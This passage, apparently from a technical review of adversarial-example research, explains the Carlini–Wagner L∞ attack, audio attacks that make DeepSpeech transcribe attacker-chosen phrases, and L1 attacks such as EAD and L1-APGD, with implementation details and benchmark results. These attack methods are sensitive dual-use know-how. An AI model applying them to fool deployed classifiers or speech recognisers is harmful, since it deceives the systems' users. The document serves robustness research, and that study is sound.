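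The L∞ attack is therefore less sensitive to the choice of c than the L2 attack, where the distance term is positive at the solution and always competes with the attack term. In the L∞ attack, when a solution exists within τ, the two terms do not conflict once descent has found it. The value of c still affects the path that descent takes, and on a neural network the path can determine whether descent finds the solution.

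### How the threshold falls

The attack wraps this minimisation in a loop:

1. Set τ to 1 and c to a very small value.
2. Minimise the penalised objective, starting from the image found in the previous round. If the result doesn't fool the classifier, double c and try again, giving up when c passes a fixed maximum.
3. If the attack succeeds with every entry below τ, keep the image, multiply τ by 0.9 and go back to step 2.
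4. If some entry stays above τ, or if no c works, stop and return the last image kept.

Carlini and Wagner's description of step 2 is ambiguous. They describe running "the L∞ adversary" at one value of c and doubling c if it fails. This could mean doubling c within each round, as above, or running the whole series of thresholds before trying another c. Programmers have implemented it both ways.

In the first round the penalty has no effect, because a pixel that must stay between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1. The attack therefore just lowers f by the fastest route. Carlini and Wagner avoid this greedy behaviour in the L2 attack by keeping c small, but in the L∞ attack the later rounds have to correct its effects.

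The warm start means that each new search needs fairly little computation. After a success at τ, every entry is at most 0.1τ above the new limit, so descent begins close to its endpoint. Carlini and Wagner say the attack takes about as long as the L2 attack run from a single starting point. That is still about 10 times slower than the iterative gradient sign method, an earlier L∞ attack that takes many small steps of fixed size.

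The threshold starts at 1, so after k reductions it is 0.9ᵏ. It falls below 1/256, roughly one brightness level in an ordinary image file, when k exceeds ln 256 / ln(1/0.9), or about 52.6. A full search therefore takes 53 reductions. At 1,000 descent steps per round, that is up to 53,000 steps even if c never has to change.

### Four pixels under a falling threshold

The toy problem with four black pixels has an exact answer under L∞ too. The weights are w = (4, 3, 2, 1), and w·δ has to reach 5. If no pixel changes by more than some amount m, then w·δ is at most 4m + 3m + 2m + m = 10m. So m must be at least 0.5, and the only perturbation that succeeds at that limit is

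δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

The largest change to any pixel was 0.67 in the L2 solution and 0.8 in the L0 solution. The L∞ solution changes the weakest pixel as much as the strongest, since doing so doesn't increase the L∞ distance.

The same bound gives the outcome of every round in the attack:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold τ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.590 | 0.531 | 0.478 |
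| Highest possible w·δ within τ | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 6.56 | 5.90 | 5.31 | 4.78 |

The attack can succeed through the seventh round but not in the eighth, so it guarantees a largest change of no more than 0.531, 6% above the true minimum. It may find a smaller one by luck, because any image within the limit satisfies the seventh round. Both (0.531, 0.531, 0.531, 0.217) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) do. The objective is zero for both, so descent does not favor the second.

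The eighth round can fail in two ways, depending on c. Below c = 1/4, raising even the strongest pixel past the limit adds more to the penalty than it takes off the classification term. All four pixels stop at 0.478, and the image doesn't fool the classifier. Above 1/4, the first pixel goes over the limit, and the result is (0.533, 0.478, 0.478, 0.478). This image fools the classifier, but its largest change exceeds even the seventh round's limit. The whole excess falls on one pixel because the penalty is an L1 sum, which depends only on the total excess. An implementation has to reject this image, so it must check the excess as well as the classification.

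More generally, if every round finds a solution whenever one exists, the search overshoots the true minimum by at most 11%, a factor of 1/0.9. Reducing τ by 1% at a time would cut the maximum error to about 1%, but getting from 1 to 1/256 would take 552 reductions. It would take fewer rounds to go back after the first failure and try thresholds between that failure and the last success. In the toy problem, the midpoints are 0.505, which succeeds, then 0.492 and 0.498, which fail. These three extra rounds bring the guaranteed distance to within 1% of the minimum.

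Gradient descent on a neural network can stall, as it can in the L0 attack, and the true minimum could then be more than 11% below the result.

A linear model also makes the L∞ problem easier. The best perturbation moves every pixel by the same amount, so an attacker needs only the sign of each weight and a search over the size of the change. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step in the direction given by the signs of the gradient. In the first version of their paper, Carlini and Wagner added a line search to find the smallest step that succeeds. In the toy problem, that search would return exactly 0.5. The more elaborate loop is useful when the gradient changes as the image changes.

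### The missing absolute value

Carlini and Wagner write the penalty as the sum of (δᵢ − τ)⁺ and the stopping test as δᵢ < τ. The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Taken literally, neither formula limits how much a pixel can darken, since a pixel darkened by 0.9 has δᵢ = −0.9, which is below any threshold.

On an all-white image, where pixels can only get darker, the printed version would never penalise a change. It would accept the same image at every threshold, so τ could fall towards zero even if some pixels had gone from white to black. This is clearly a slip in the notation, because a few lines earlier the paper describes the largest entry as largest "in absolute value".

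The absolute value appears in Carlini (2016), in *carlini.py*, an adapted copy of the original L∞ script. It sums the excesses as the paper does, but it lacks the outer loop. It fixes τ at 0.3 and tries to fool the model within that limit, so it is a fixed-budget attack rather than a search for the smallest change. A comment still describes a factor for decreasing τ, although the setting is gone. The script multiplies c by 10 after each failure and stops once c exceeds 20. If it fails, it may return its latest attempt or the original image, so the user has to check whether the result is adversarial.

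Two other implementations keep the falling threshold. One is Villalba (2020), in *hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_linf*, from the same toolkit as the speech version of the L0 attack. The other is *attack_cw.py*, whose comments describe it as an adaptation of the L2 attack in the Foolbox library. Both take absolute values and add a shortcut. After a success, they measure the largest change in the image and, if it is below τ, lower τ to that value before multiplying by 0.9.

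The shortcut can save many rounds. If the first success has a largest change of 0.3, the next threshold is 0.27, and the plain schedule would need 13 reductions to get below that. The shortcut can also improve the answer. In the toy problem, if Adam worked directly on the pixel values, its step scaling would raise all four pixels at the same rate. Stopping at the first success would then give a largest change just above 0.5. The next round, with a threshold of about 0.45, would fail, and the attack would return that result, which is very close to the optimum. Plain gradient descent would gain less, because it would stop at the L2 solution, with a largest change of 0.67, and continue from a threshold of 0.6.

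Both loops end when τ reaches 1/256. This is a sensible stopping point for images, because a smaller limit would not allow a change of even one brightness level after rounding.

### How implementations decide that a round has succeeded

The implementations differ more in how they handle c. Villalba's code doubles c within a round, from 0.001 up to 2,000,000, and carries the successful value into the next round. *attack_cw.py* instead goes through the thresholds at one value of c, then picks another. It multiplies c by 10 until a value works, then searches between the highest value that failed and the lowest that worked, trying five values in all by default. For each new c, it starts from the original image, at the threshold where it stopped with the last successful c, so the warm start applies only between thresholds tried at the same c.

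Villalba also averages the excesses instead of adding them, which has the same effect as multiplying c by the number of pixels. Villalba's starting value of 0.001 is equivalent to 0.784 in the paper's formula for a 784-pixel digit, and to 16 for one second of speech at 16,000 samples per second. This probably matters little when a solution exists within τ, but from the start it gives misclassification more weight relative to keeping the changes within τ.

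A more serious difference is that Villalba's code counts a round as successful as soon as f is below 0.0001, without checking whether the changes are within τ. By default it also stops descent at the first success, and each round starts from the previous successful image with a tiny random disturbance. If the disturbed image still fools the classifier, the round ends before descent has changed the image it returns. The code then lowers τ and repeats this, so τ could fall all the way to 1/256 while the image hardly changes.

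The disturbance will sometimes make the attack fail, since the image may be only just misclassified. Descent then runs until f is small again and may shrink some of the large changes. Even so, the final τ is a poor measure of the perturbation's size, so anyone using the code should measure the returned image directly.

Turning off the early stop would not fully fix this. In the toy problem, a round at τ = 0.478 with a large c would end at (0.533, 0.478, 0.478, 0.478), and the code would count it as a success. As τ fell, the penalty would approach the plain L1 distance, and exact minimisation would concentrate the change on the strongest pixels. Near τ = 1/256, the result would be about (1, 0.33, 0, 0). Because the code keeps the latest success, it would replace a nearly optimal L∞ perturbation with one twice as large.

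The adapted copy of Carlini's script avoids the problem by testing the whole objective. A round ends early only if c·f plus the total excess is below 0.0001c, so pixels can exceed the limit only very slightly. *attack_cw.py* doesn't check the excess either, but it continues descending after the first success until progress stalls. It also relies on Foolbox to keep the closest adversarial image from the entire search, measured by L∞, so a bad late round can't replace a better earlier image.

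### A shrinking cap on sound

Two years after the image attacks, *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used a falling limit to attack speech recognition. The attack adds a quiet sound to a recording so that the system transcribes a phrase the attacker chose. Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech, with full access to the model.

They measured the added sound in decibels relative to the recording:

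dB(δ) − dB(x), where dB(v) = 20·log₁₀(maxᵢ |vᵢ|).

Here too, the paper omits the absolute value. The measure depends only on the loudest sample of each sound, so it is the L∞ distance on a logarithmic scale. At −20 dB the largest change is a tenth of the recording's loudest sample, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth.

To avoid the oscillation they had met with images, Carlini and Wagner don't minimise this measure directly. They instead solve

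minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·ℓ(x + δ) subject to dB(δ) − dB(x) ≤ τ,

where ℓ is the attack loss for the chosen phrase. They begin with a generous τ, lower it after finding a solution and resume from there, until they can find no solution.

Unlike the threshold in the image attack, τ is a hard cap here. The change to a sample cannot exceed it, even temporarily, so any successful recording is within the limit. The squared L2 term also keeps pulling the samples towards their original values, even when the changes are below the cap. Nothing does this in the image attack, where only the next cut in τ can make the perturbation smaller. Projected gradient descent, a later image attack, also uses a hard cap but normally fixes its size in advance.

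The attack loss was harder to design for speech than for images, because a speech recogniser doesn't choose from a short list of classes. DeepSpeech divides the sound into 50 frames per second and gives a probability for each character in each frame. It then merges repeated characters and removes blanks, so many character sequences produce the same phrase. Carlini and Wagner first used the model's training loss, CTC loss, which is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all the sequences that produce the target phrase.

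Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test clips from Mozilla's Common Voice dataset and chose 10 incorrect target phrases at random for each. The attack produced the exact target phrase every time. The average distortion was −31 dB, which means the largest change was about 2.8% of the recording's loudest sample. The 95% interval ran from −15 to −45 dB, or from about 18% to 0.6%. Generating one example took about an hour on a single graphics processor, but generating 10 together cut the time to a few minutes each.

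CTC loss has the same fault as cross-entropy on images. It keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of characters it already transcribes correctly. Carlini and Wagner therefore took the sequence of characters from a first successful attack and ran a second one, with a loss based on the margin in each frame and a separate c for each character. The average distortion fell to −38 dB, less than half its earlier amplitude. The result reliably worked only when the system picked the most likely character in each frame. With a beam search, which compares many possible transcriptions, the output was often close to the chosen phrase but didn't match it.

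The sign-based shortcut that solves the linear toy problem is not enough for targeted attacks on speech recognition. Carlini and Wagner compared moving along the fast gradient sign direction with moving towards a known adversarial recording. The sign direction reduced the loss faster at first, but the loss soon levelled off, before the recording was transcribed as the target phrase. A single step could still cause a wrong transcription, but not a chosen one.

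The code in the attack's repository, *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2017), differs from the version used for the paper, according to its instructions. Every ten steps, it checks whether the transcription matches. After a match, it lowers the cap to the largest change present, if that is smaller, and then multiplies the cap by 0.8. A factor closer to 1 gives better results and a smaller one is faster, according to a comment in the code. A factor of 0.8 covers the range from 1 to 1/256 in 25 reductions, instead of the 53 needed with 0.9. Its worst-case overshoot is 25%, or about 1.9 dB, which is small compared with the 30 dB spread between recordings.

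The speech code also runs for a fixed number of steps, 1,000 by default, instead of stopping when it fails to meet a cap. After each success it tightens the cap and continues the same descent, and at the end it returns the last recording that worked. More steps can therefore lead to a quieter result, whereas the image attack ends at the first threshold it cannot meet.

A fixed stopping point is harder to justify for sound than for images. Villalba's code stops at 1/256 for every input. If the samples lie between −1 and 1, that is 128 steps of 16-bit audio, or 48 dB below the loudest possible sample. For a quiet recording that peaks at 0.1, it is only 28 dB below the peak, which is louder than the average distortion Carlini and Wagner achieved. Setting the limit relative to each recording, as their attack does, avoids this problem.

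## L1 attacks built from the Carlini–Wagner loss

The L0 and L∞ attacks run in rounds because gradient descent cannot minimise their distances directly. An L1 attack does not need rounds, because the L1 distance has a useful gradient except where a pixel's change is exactly zero, and a simple correction after each step handles that case.

### Why L1 stands in for L0

L1 is the usual substitute for L0 because it is convex and minimizing it still tends to leave most pixels unchanged. For a pixel changed by δ, the squared L2 distance has a slope of 2δ, which shrinks as the pixel nears its original value, so a pixel that helps the attack even slightly keeps some of its change. The L1 distance has the same slope for a change of 0.001 as for a change of 0.5, so a pixel that helps the attack by less than that slope returns to its original value.

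L1 also gives a lower bound on L0. No pixel value can change by more than 1, so the sum of the changes cannot exceed the number of values changed. L1 is the largest convex function that never exceeds that number.

In the toy problem with four black pixels, w = (4, 3, 2, 1) and w·δ has to reach 5. Each unit of change to the first pixel contributes 4, more than any other pixel offers, so the cheapest plan under L1 is to raise it to its limit of 1. The second pixel supplies the remaining 1 by rising a third of the way. The solution is

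δ = (1, 0.33, 0, 0),

with an L1 distance of 1.33. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, prove the general rule for a linear model: push the pixel with the largest gradient to its limit, then the next, until the budget runs out. The solutions that the L0, L2 and L∞ attacks aim for in this problem have L1 distances of 1.4, 1.67 and 2. Since no successful perturbation can have an L1 distance below 1.33, at least two pixels have to change, and two is indeed the L0 minimum.

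Minimizing L1 distance doesn't always minimize L0 distance, because L1 adds up the sizes of the changes while L0 counts the changed pixels. Turning one pixel from black to white adds as much L1 distance as changing a hundred pixels by 0.01 each. In the two-pixel problem on which the L0 attack failed, pixel A has weight 4 and can rise by 0.5, pixel B has weight 3 and can rise by 1, and the weighted sum has to reach 3. Changing B alone works, at an L1 distance of 1. Raising A by 0.5 and B by about 0.33 also works, at a distance of about 0.83, so even a perfect L1 attack changes two pixels when changing one would be enough.

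### The elastic-net attack

EAD, the elastic-net attack by Chen and colleagues, adds an L1 penalty to the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

The attack loss f is the Carlini–Wagner loss, and β sets the weight of the L1 distance. When β = 0, the problem is the same one that the L2 attack solves.

Statisticians call the combination of L1 and squared L2 penalties an elastic net, and use it to select relevant variables from a large set. The L2 part helps them keep groups of variables that carry similar information. In an attack, the same property can work against sparsity. Suppose again that a nearly white pixel with weight 10 can rise by only 0.2, that three black pixels have weight 1, and that the weighted changes must total 2.7. The nearly white pixel supplies 2 and the black pixels supply the other 0.7. The L1 distance is 0.9 however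 the black pixels share their part, but the L2 term is smallest when they share it equally, so the elastic net changes all four pixels when two would be enough.

Chen and colleagues tried the obvious approach to the new problem on MNIST, keeping the tanh variable and the Adam optimiser from the L2 attack and adding the penalty to the objective. Changing β had little effect on the results. Raising it from 0 to 0.01 reduced the average L1 distance only from 22.46 to 22.27. Changing β had similarly little effect with three other optimisers.

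They blame the kink in the L1 distance at zero, which ordinary gradient methods handle inefficiently. Suppose changing a pixel that started at 0.5 doesn't help the attack, and each step moves the pixel 0.005 towards 0.5. From 0.502 it goes to 0.497, then back to 0.502, and it never lands on 0.5. The standard remedy also can't be used with the tanh variable, because it needs the L1 penalty to act directly on the pixel values.

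### Shrinking pixels back to their original values

The remedy is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). Each iteration first takes a gradient step on the smooth part of the objective, c·f + ‖δ‖₂², ignoring the L1 penalty. It then accounts for the penalty by moving every pixel back towards its original value by β, or exactly to that value if the pixel is within β of it.

For a pixel with an original value of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the rule works like this:

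| Value after the gradient step | Change from the original | Value after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | +0.06 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

The same rule keeps pixels within their range. If the gradient step takes the pixel to 1.15, shrinkage brings it to 1.05 and the attack clips it to 1.

The rule gives the exact value of z that minimises ½(z − v)² + β|z − x₀|, where v is the value after the gradient step, x₀ is the original value and z is the new value. Above x₀, the slope is z − v + β, which is zero at z = v − β. Below x₀, the slope is zero at z = v + β. For v = 0.56, x₀ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the first candidate is 0.46, which is not above x₀, and the second is 0.66, which is not below it. The minimum is therefore at the kink, where z = 0.5. Lecture notes from Stanford derive the same three cases for a variable that shrinks towards zero.

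EAD uses a faster variant with momentum, which moves each image a little farther in the direction of its last step before computing the next gradient. Clipping does not disrupt this momentum the way Carlini and Wagner had feared, because EAD computes the momentum from images it has already shrunk and clipped.

After EAD returns a pixel to its original value, the next gradient step can move it again. If the step moves the pixel by more than β, part of the change survives. At EAD's usual β of 0.001 and starting step size of 0.01, this happens whenever the slope of c·f at that pixel exceeds 0.1. EAD can therefore use a pixel that looked useless early in the search once changes to other pixels make it useful, whereas the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack freezes such a pixel permanently.

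### The missing step size

EAD's rule shrinks by a different amount than the textbook method. *The Proximal Gradient Method*, a textbook chapter, and the Stanford notes both give this amount as the penalty's weight times the step size. Chen and colleagues shrink by the weight β alone, and the proof of optimality in their supplement omits the step size at the same point.

The difference is large because the step size is small. An algorithm that takes steps of size α and shrinks by β converges to the same point as the textbook method with a penalty weight of β/α. EAD's step size starts at 0.01 and decreases, so the L1 distance is weighted at least 100 times as heavily as in the printed objective. The table gives the exact elastic-net solutions to the four-pixel problem for several weights, with the β that produces each weight at the starting step size.

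| Actual L1 weight | β in EAD | Solution | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0.67, 0.50, 0.33, 0.17) | 1.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | (0.68, 0.50, 0.32, 0.13) | 1.63 |
| 1 | 0.01 | (0.81, 0.48, 0.16, 0) | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.02 | (0.92, 0.44, 0, 0) | 1.36 |
| 3.33 or more | 0.033 or more | (1, 0.33, 0, 0) | 1.33 |

If the weight really were 0.001, the solution would match the L2 solution to two decimal places.

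This casts doubt on part of the case against the tanh variable. With Adam and the tanh variable, β = 0.01 is the true weight of the L1 distance. For a given c, this weight reduces each pixel's change by only 0.005, little more than one brightness level. The largest pixel change on MNIST averages about 0.5, so even a correct solver's results should hardly depend on β.

Chen and colleagues' tables allow a fairer comparison, between the tanh version at β = 0.01 and EAD at β = 0.0001, where the L1 weights start out equal. On CIFAR-10, where the changes are much smaller, the tanh version lowers the average L1 distance by 15% compared with β = 0, and EAD lowers it by 22%. On MNIST the reductions are 1% and 7%. EAD still does better, perhaps partly because its L1 weight grows as its steps shrink, but the gap is far narrower than when both use the same β. Chen and colleagues did not report results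 for the tanh version with weights of 0.1 or 1, which would have settled the comparison.

The effect of β depends on the schedule of step sizes, so anyone who changes the step size has to tune β again. The adversarial examples that EAD finds are still valid.

### Results on undefended networks

Chen and colleagues tested EAD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with networks modelled on Carlini and Wagner's, and on ImageNet with Inception v3. They chose 1,000 correctly classified test images from each of the two smaller datasets, and 100 images and nine wrong classes for ImageNet. They ran both EAD and the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack for 1,000 steps at each of nine values of c, with β = 0.001 for EAD.

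An attack of this kind finds many successful images as it runs, and EAD uses one of two rules to choose which to return. The elastic-net rule picks the image with the smallest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², and the L1 rule picks the one with the smallest L1 distance. The table gives average L1, L2 and L∞ distances, in that order, for attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
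|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 22.46, 1.97, 0.51 | 13.62, 0.39, 0.04 | 232.2, 0.71, 0.03 |
| Iterative gradient, L1 version | 32.94, 2.61, 0.59 | 17.53, 0.50, 0.06 | 526.4, 1.61, 0.05 |
| EAD, elastic-net rule | 17.40, 2.00, 0.59 | 8.18, 0.50, 0.10 | 69.5, 1.56, 0.24 |
| EAD, L1 rule | 14.11, 2.21, 0.77 | 6.07, 0.61, 0.17 | 40.9, 1.60, 0.29 |

Every attack in the table succeeded on every image, except the iterative gradient method, which succeeded on only 77% of ImageNet images. Compared with the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, EAD with the L1 rule reduced the L1 distance by 37% on MNIST, 55% on CIFAR-10 and 82% on ImageNet. But it changed some pixels much more. On ImageNet, the largest change rose from 3% of the brightness range to 29%.

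Chen and colleagues emphasise the comparison with the iterative gradient method, the existing L1 attack, but it is a weak baseline. The method's L1 version only rescales the gradient to a chosen L1 length, so each step goes in the same direction as in the L2 version and changes nearly every pixel. Even the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, which does not try to minimise L1, beat it on all three datasets.

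At β = 0.001, the elastic-net rule is almost an L2 rule. On MNIST, the L1 term contributes about 0.02 to the total and the squared L2 term about 4. The final selection barely depends on L1, so the lower L1 distances under this rule must come from the shrinkage during the search. The L1 rule lowers the L1 distance by another 19% on MNIST and 41% on ImageNet just by choosing a different image from the search.

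Increasing β generally reduces the L1 distance, up to a point. With the L1 rule on CIFAR-10, the average L1 distance fell from 11.03 at β = 0.00001 to 5.15 at β = 0.005, then rose to 6.57 at β = 0.05. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to excessive shrinkage. On MNIST, the average levelled off at about 11.6. The L2 and L∞ distances rose as the L1 distance fell, and Chen and colleagues chose β = 0.001 as a compromise.

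The EAD paper does not report how many pixels the attack changed, so its experiments do not show how well EAD works as an L0 attack. The Carlini–Wagner L0 attack changes 16 pixels on average on MNIST, and each pixel can change by at most 1, so the average L1 distance of its perturbations cannot exceed 16. That limit is below the L2 attack's average of 22.46 and not far above EAD's 14.11, but the comparison is rough because the L0 result comes from different images and trained networks.

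Chen and colleagues built their code on Carlini and Wagner's L2 code, and their attack later became a common test of defended models. According to the code's instructions, users can speed up the attack by fixing c at a large value instead of searching over it. That would save most of the computation, but it risks the greedy behaviour that the search is meant to prevent.

### Searching within an L1 budget

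Newer L1 attacks mostly don't use β and c. L1-APGD, by Croce and Hein, sets a fixed L1 budget and projects the image back whenever a step exceeds it.

Croce and Hein found that earlier attacks of this type wasted part of their budget. These attacks first projected the perturbation onto the set of perturbations within the L1 budget, ignoring the limits on pixel values, and then clipped the pixels to between 0 and 1. In the four-pixel problem, suppose the budget is 1.33 and a step has reached (2, 1, 0, 0). The L1 projection subtracts 0.83 from both changes, which gives (1.17, 0.17, 0, 0), and clipping then gives (1, 0.17, 0, 0). This uses only 1.17 of the budget, and w·δ is 4.5, so the attack fails. A projection that respects both limits at once subtracts only 0.67 and caps the first change at 1, which gives (1, 0.33, 0, 0), and the attack succeeds. Croce and Hein show that this exact projection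 takes essentially no longer to compute.

The pixel limits also affect which pixel values each step should change. For a linear model, the best single step would put the whole budget on one value if there were no limits, but with them it changes more than 24 values on average for a budget of 12 on a random image. L1-APGD starts by changing a fifth of all the values in each step, then changes fewer as the search goes on, based on how many values in the best image so far differ from the original.

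The attack also begins with a looser limit than the permitted L1 distance. It spends 30% of its steps searching within three times that distance, 30% within twice that distance, and the rest within the permitted distance, starting each phase from the previous result. Like the falling threshold in the Carlini–Wagner L∞ attack, this schedule finds an easy solution before tightening the limit, but it has only three stages and ends at a limit the user chose.

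The L1 version of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning, combines L1-APGD with FAB, a minimum-norm attack, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and so still works when the model's gradients are misleading. It runs L1-APGD five times with cross-entropy and five times with a rescaled version of the Carlini–Wagner margin, using random restarts and 100 steps per run. Croce and Hein compared AutoAttack with EAD on 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers, nearly all of them trained for robustness, at an L1 budget of 12. Each classifier's accuracy was 2.6 to 17.9 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under EAD, even though EAD had 9,000 steps per image.

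Cinà and colleagues also place EAD behind newer methods. Their optimality score is 100 for an attack that always matches the smallest perturbation found by any attack in the benchmark. Among L1 attacks on CIFAR-10, PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack from 2021, came first with 93.2, L1-APGD scored 90.9, and EAD was fifth with 70. On ImageNet, EAD was again fifth, but its score of 90.7 was closer to the leader's 98, and it ran more than four times as fast as any of the four attacks above it. The benchmark stops an attack after 2,000 passes through the model, or about 1,000 ordinary steps. Chen and colleagues used 9,000 steps in their experiments, so EAD may have had too few steps in the benchmark to find a good c.

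EAD's results also depend on which software library is used. The EAD scores above come from Foolbox. The version in the ART library scored 53.3 on CIFAR-10 and failed on 15% of images, which put it among the worst L1 attacks in the benchmark.

### How concentrated an L1 attack has to be

EAD's results on ImageNet suggest that a small L1 distance requires large changes to a few pixels. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested whether successful L1 attacks need such large changes by keeping the L1 budget fixed and capping the change to any single colour value.

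They ran three attacks, including L1-APGD, on six undefended combinations of model and dataset, for a total of 18 settings. The L1 budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet. In each setting, they capped the largest change and looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success rate. A cap of 32/255, about an eighth of the brightness range, met this target in every setting, and a cap of 2/255 met it in some. At the chosen caps, the median attack kept 97% of its success rate while its largest change fell by 80%.

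The attacks had to account for the cap from the start. Shirian and colleagues also tried running an attack without the cap and then reducing any changes that exceeded it. On CIFAR-10, with a cap of 16/255, this reduced the success rate of FMN, a minimum-norm attack, to 4%. FMN succeeded on 92% of images when it enforced the cap at every step, because it could then compensate by changing other pixels more.

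Despite these findings, the smallest L1 perturbations may still be concentrated in a few pixels. Most of the uncapped attacks succeeded on about 90% of images or more, so the budget was probably larger than many images required. In the four-pixel problem, a budget of 2 allows an evenly spread perturbation, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), to succeed. At the minimum budget of 1.33, only (1, 0.33, 0, 0) works. EAD, unlike the attacks in the study, tries to use no more L1 change than each image requires.

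The uncapped attacks were also not always a good baseline. On one ImageNet model, L1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. A perfect attack would do at least as well without the cap, because every capped perturbation is still allowed. Results were mixed for adversarially trained models, which are trained on adversarial examples. For two of them, L1-APGD fell short of the 95% standard under every cap.

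### Between L1 and L2

The formula (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) gives the L1 distance when p = 1 and the L2 distance when p = 2. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) studied values of p between 1 and 2. They attacked nine types of image classifier on four datasets, and for each p they chose the budget that cut a model's accuracy to a third of its normal level.

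Both of the study's sparsity measures peaked near p = 1.3 rather than at p = 1, and for adversarially trained models that peak was the highest point in the whole range. Smoothness (how gradually the perturbation varies across the image) rose with p and levelled off at about 1.4. Duhme and colleagues conclude that values of p from 1.3 to 1.5 give the best balance of sparsity and smoothness.

Their measures capture how unequally the change is distributed rather than how many pixels changed, so a pixel that has changed very slightly counts almost as if it had not changed at all. In the four-pixel problem, for example, the best solution at p = 1.3 is about (0.93, 0.36, 0.09, 0.01), which changes all four pixels but puts most of the change in the first two. For a linear model, the best solution for any p above 1 changes every pixel that has some effect, so by L0 this solution is no better than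 the L2 one.

The result at p = 1 also depends on the algorithm. Duhme and colleagues used L1-APGD at p = 1 and Auto-Frank-Wolfe from p = 1.01 upwards, because Auto-Frank-Wolfe does not work at exactly 1. The distances at p = 1 and p = 1.01 are almost identical, yet L1-APGD changed more pixels than Auto-Frank-Wolfe on most models. Duhme and colleagues give this switch as the main reason why sparsity does not keep rising towards p = 1. The finding is therefore better evidence about L1-APGD, which does not favour changing fewer pixels once it is within its budget, than about the L1 distance.

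## Experiments on undefended image classifiers

Carlini and Wagner first tried their three attacks on classifiers that had no protection against adversarial examples. They published one set of results in 2016 and a larger, redesigned set in 2017. Both sets cover networks of that period, two of which were small even then. Later attacks have found smaller image changes that fool a classifier.

### The design of the 2017 comparison

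For the 2017 version, Carlini and Wagner trained an MNIST network that reached 99.5% accuracy and a CIFAR-10 network that reached 80%. The best CIFAR-10 networks at the time reached about 95%. For ImageNet they used the existing Inception v3 network. They attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 classified correctly.

Some wrong classes are much easier to reach than others, so the paper reports three cases. The average case uses a wrong class chosen at random. For the other two, Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on every wrong class and kept the one that needed the smallest change (best case) or the largest change (worst case). ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so they approximated its best and worst cases with 100 random target classes.

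An attack succeeded if it produced the target class, however much it changed the image, so even a 100% success rate means little without the distance. The average distance covers only the successes. This makes weak attacks look better than they are, because they tend to fail on the images that need the largest changes.

The table gives the average distance in the best, average and worst cases, in that order. JSMA-Z is a version of JSMA that works from the logits.

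| Attack | Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | pixels changed | 8.5, 16, 33 | 5.9, 13, 24 |
| JSMA-Z | pixels changed | 20, 56, 180 | 20, 58, 150 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | L2 | 1.36, 1.76, 2.60 | 0.17, 0.33, 0.51 |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞ | L∞ | 0.13, 0.16, 0.23 | 0.0092, 0.013, 0.019 |
| Iterative gradient sign | L∞ | 0.14, 0.19, 0.26 | 0.0078, 0.014, 0.023 |

Every attack in the table always succeeded, except that JSMA-Z failed on 2% of MNIST images in the worst case.

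The best-case figures for CIFAR-10 may be too low, because the network already misclassifies a fifth of the images and the attacks don't need to change those. Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem on ImageNet by leaving out misclassified images. On CIFAR-10 it affects all the attacks, so it matters less for comparing them.

### How large the lead was

The L0 attack had the clearest lead. In the average case, it changed 2% of the pixels in an MNIST digit and 1.3% of those in a CIFAR-10 image. JSMA-Z changed 3.5 times as many pixels on MNIST and 4.5 times as many on CIFAR-10. A version of JSMA that uses softmax probabilities did better than JSMA-Z on MNIST, where it changed 45 pixels on average, 2.8 times as many as the L0 attack. It did worse than JSMA-Z on CIFAR-10, where it changed 110.

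For L2, the main comparison was with DeepFool. DeepFool accepts any wrong class, so its results are comparable only to the Carlini–Wagner attack's best case, which uses whichever wrong class needs the smallest change. DeepFool's average distances were 2.11 on MNIST and 0.85 on CIFAR-10, about 1.6 and 5 times those of the Carlini–Wagner attack. The MNIST ratio is below the 2-to-10-fold improvement over the best earlier attacks that Carlini and Wagner report for their L0 and L2 attacks. Their best case also requires nine targeted attacks per image, while DeepFool needs one run.

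The L∞ attack barely improved on the iterative gradient sign method, with a mean distortion of 0.16 against 0.19 on MNIST and 0.013 against 0.014 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call their L∞ results comparable in quality to earlier work. Their own table contradicts their other claim, that their attacks find closer adversarial examples for every distance and dataset. In the best case on CIFAR-10, the older method averaged 0.0078 and theirs 0.0092.

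In brightness levels, that is 2.0 against 2.3, a difference nobody would see. But the 18% gap is larger than the 11% that the falling threshold can cause by itself, so either some rounds failed when they could have succeeded, or rounding to whole brightness levels made the changes larger.

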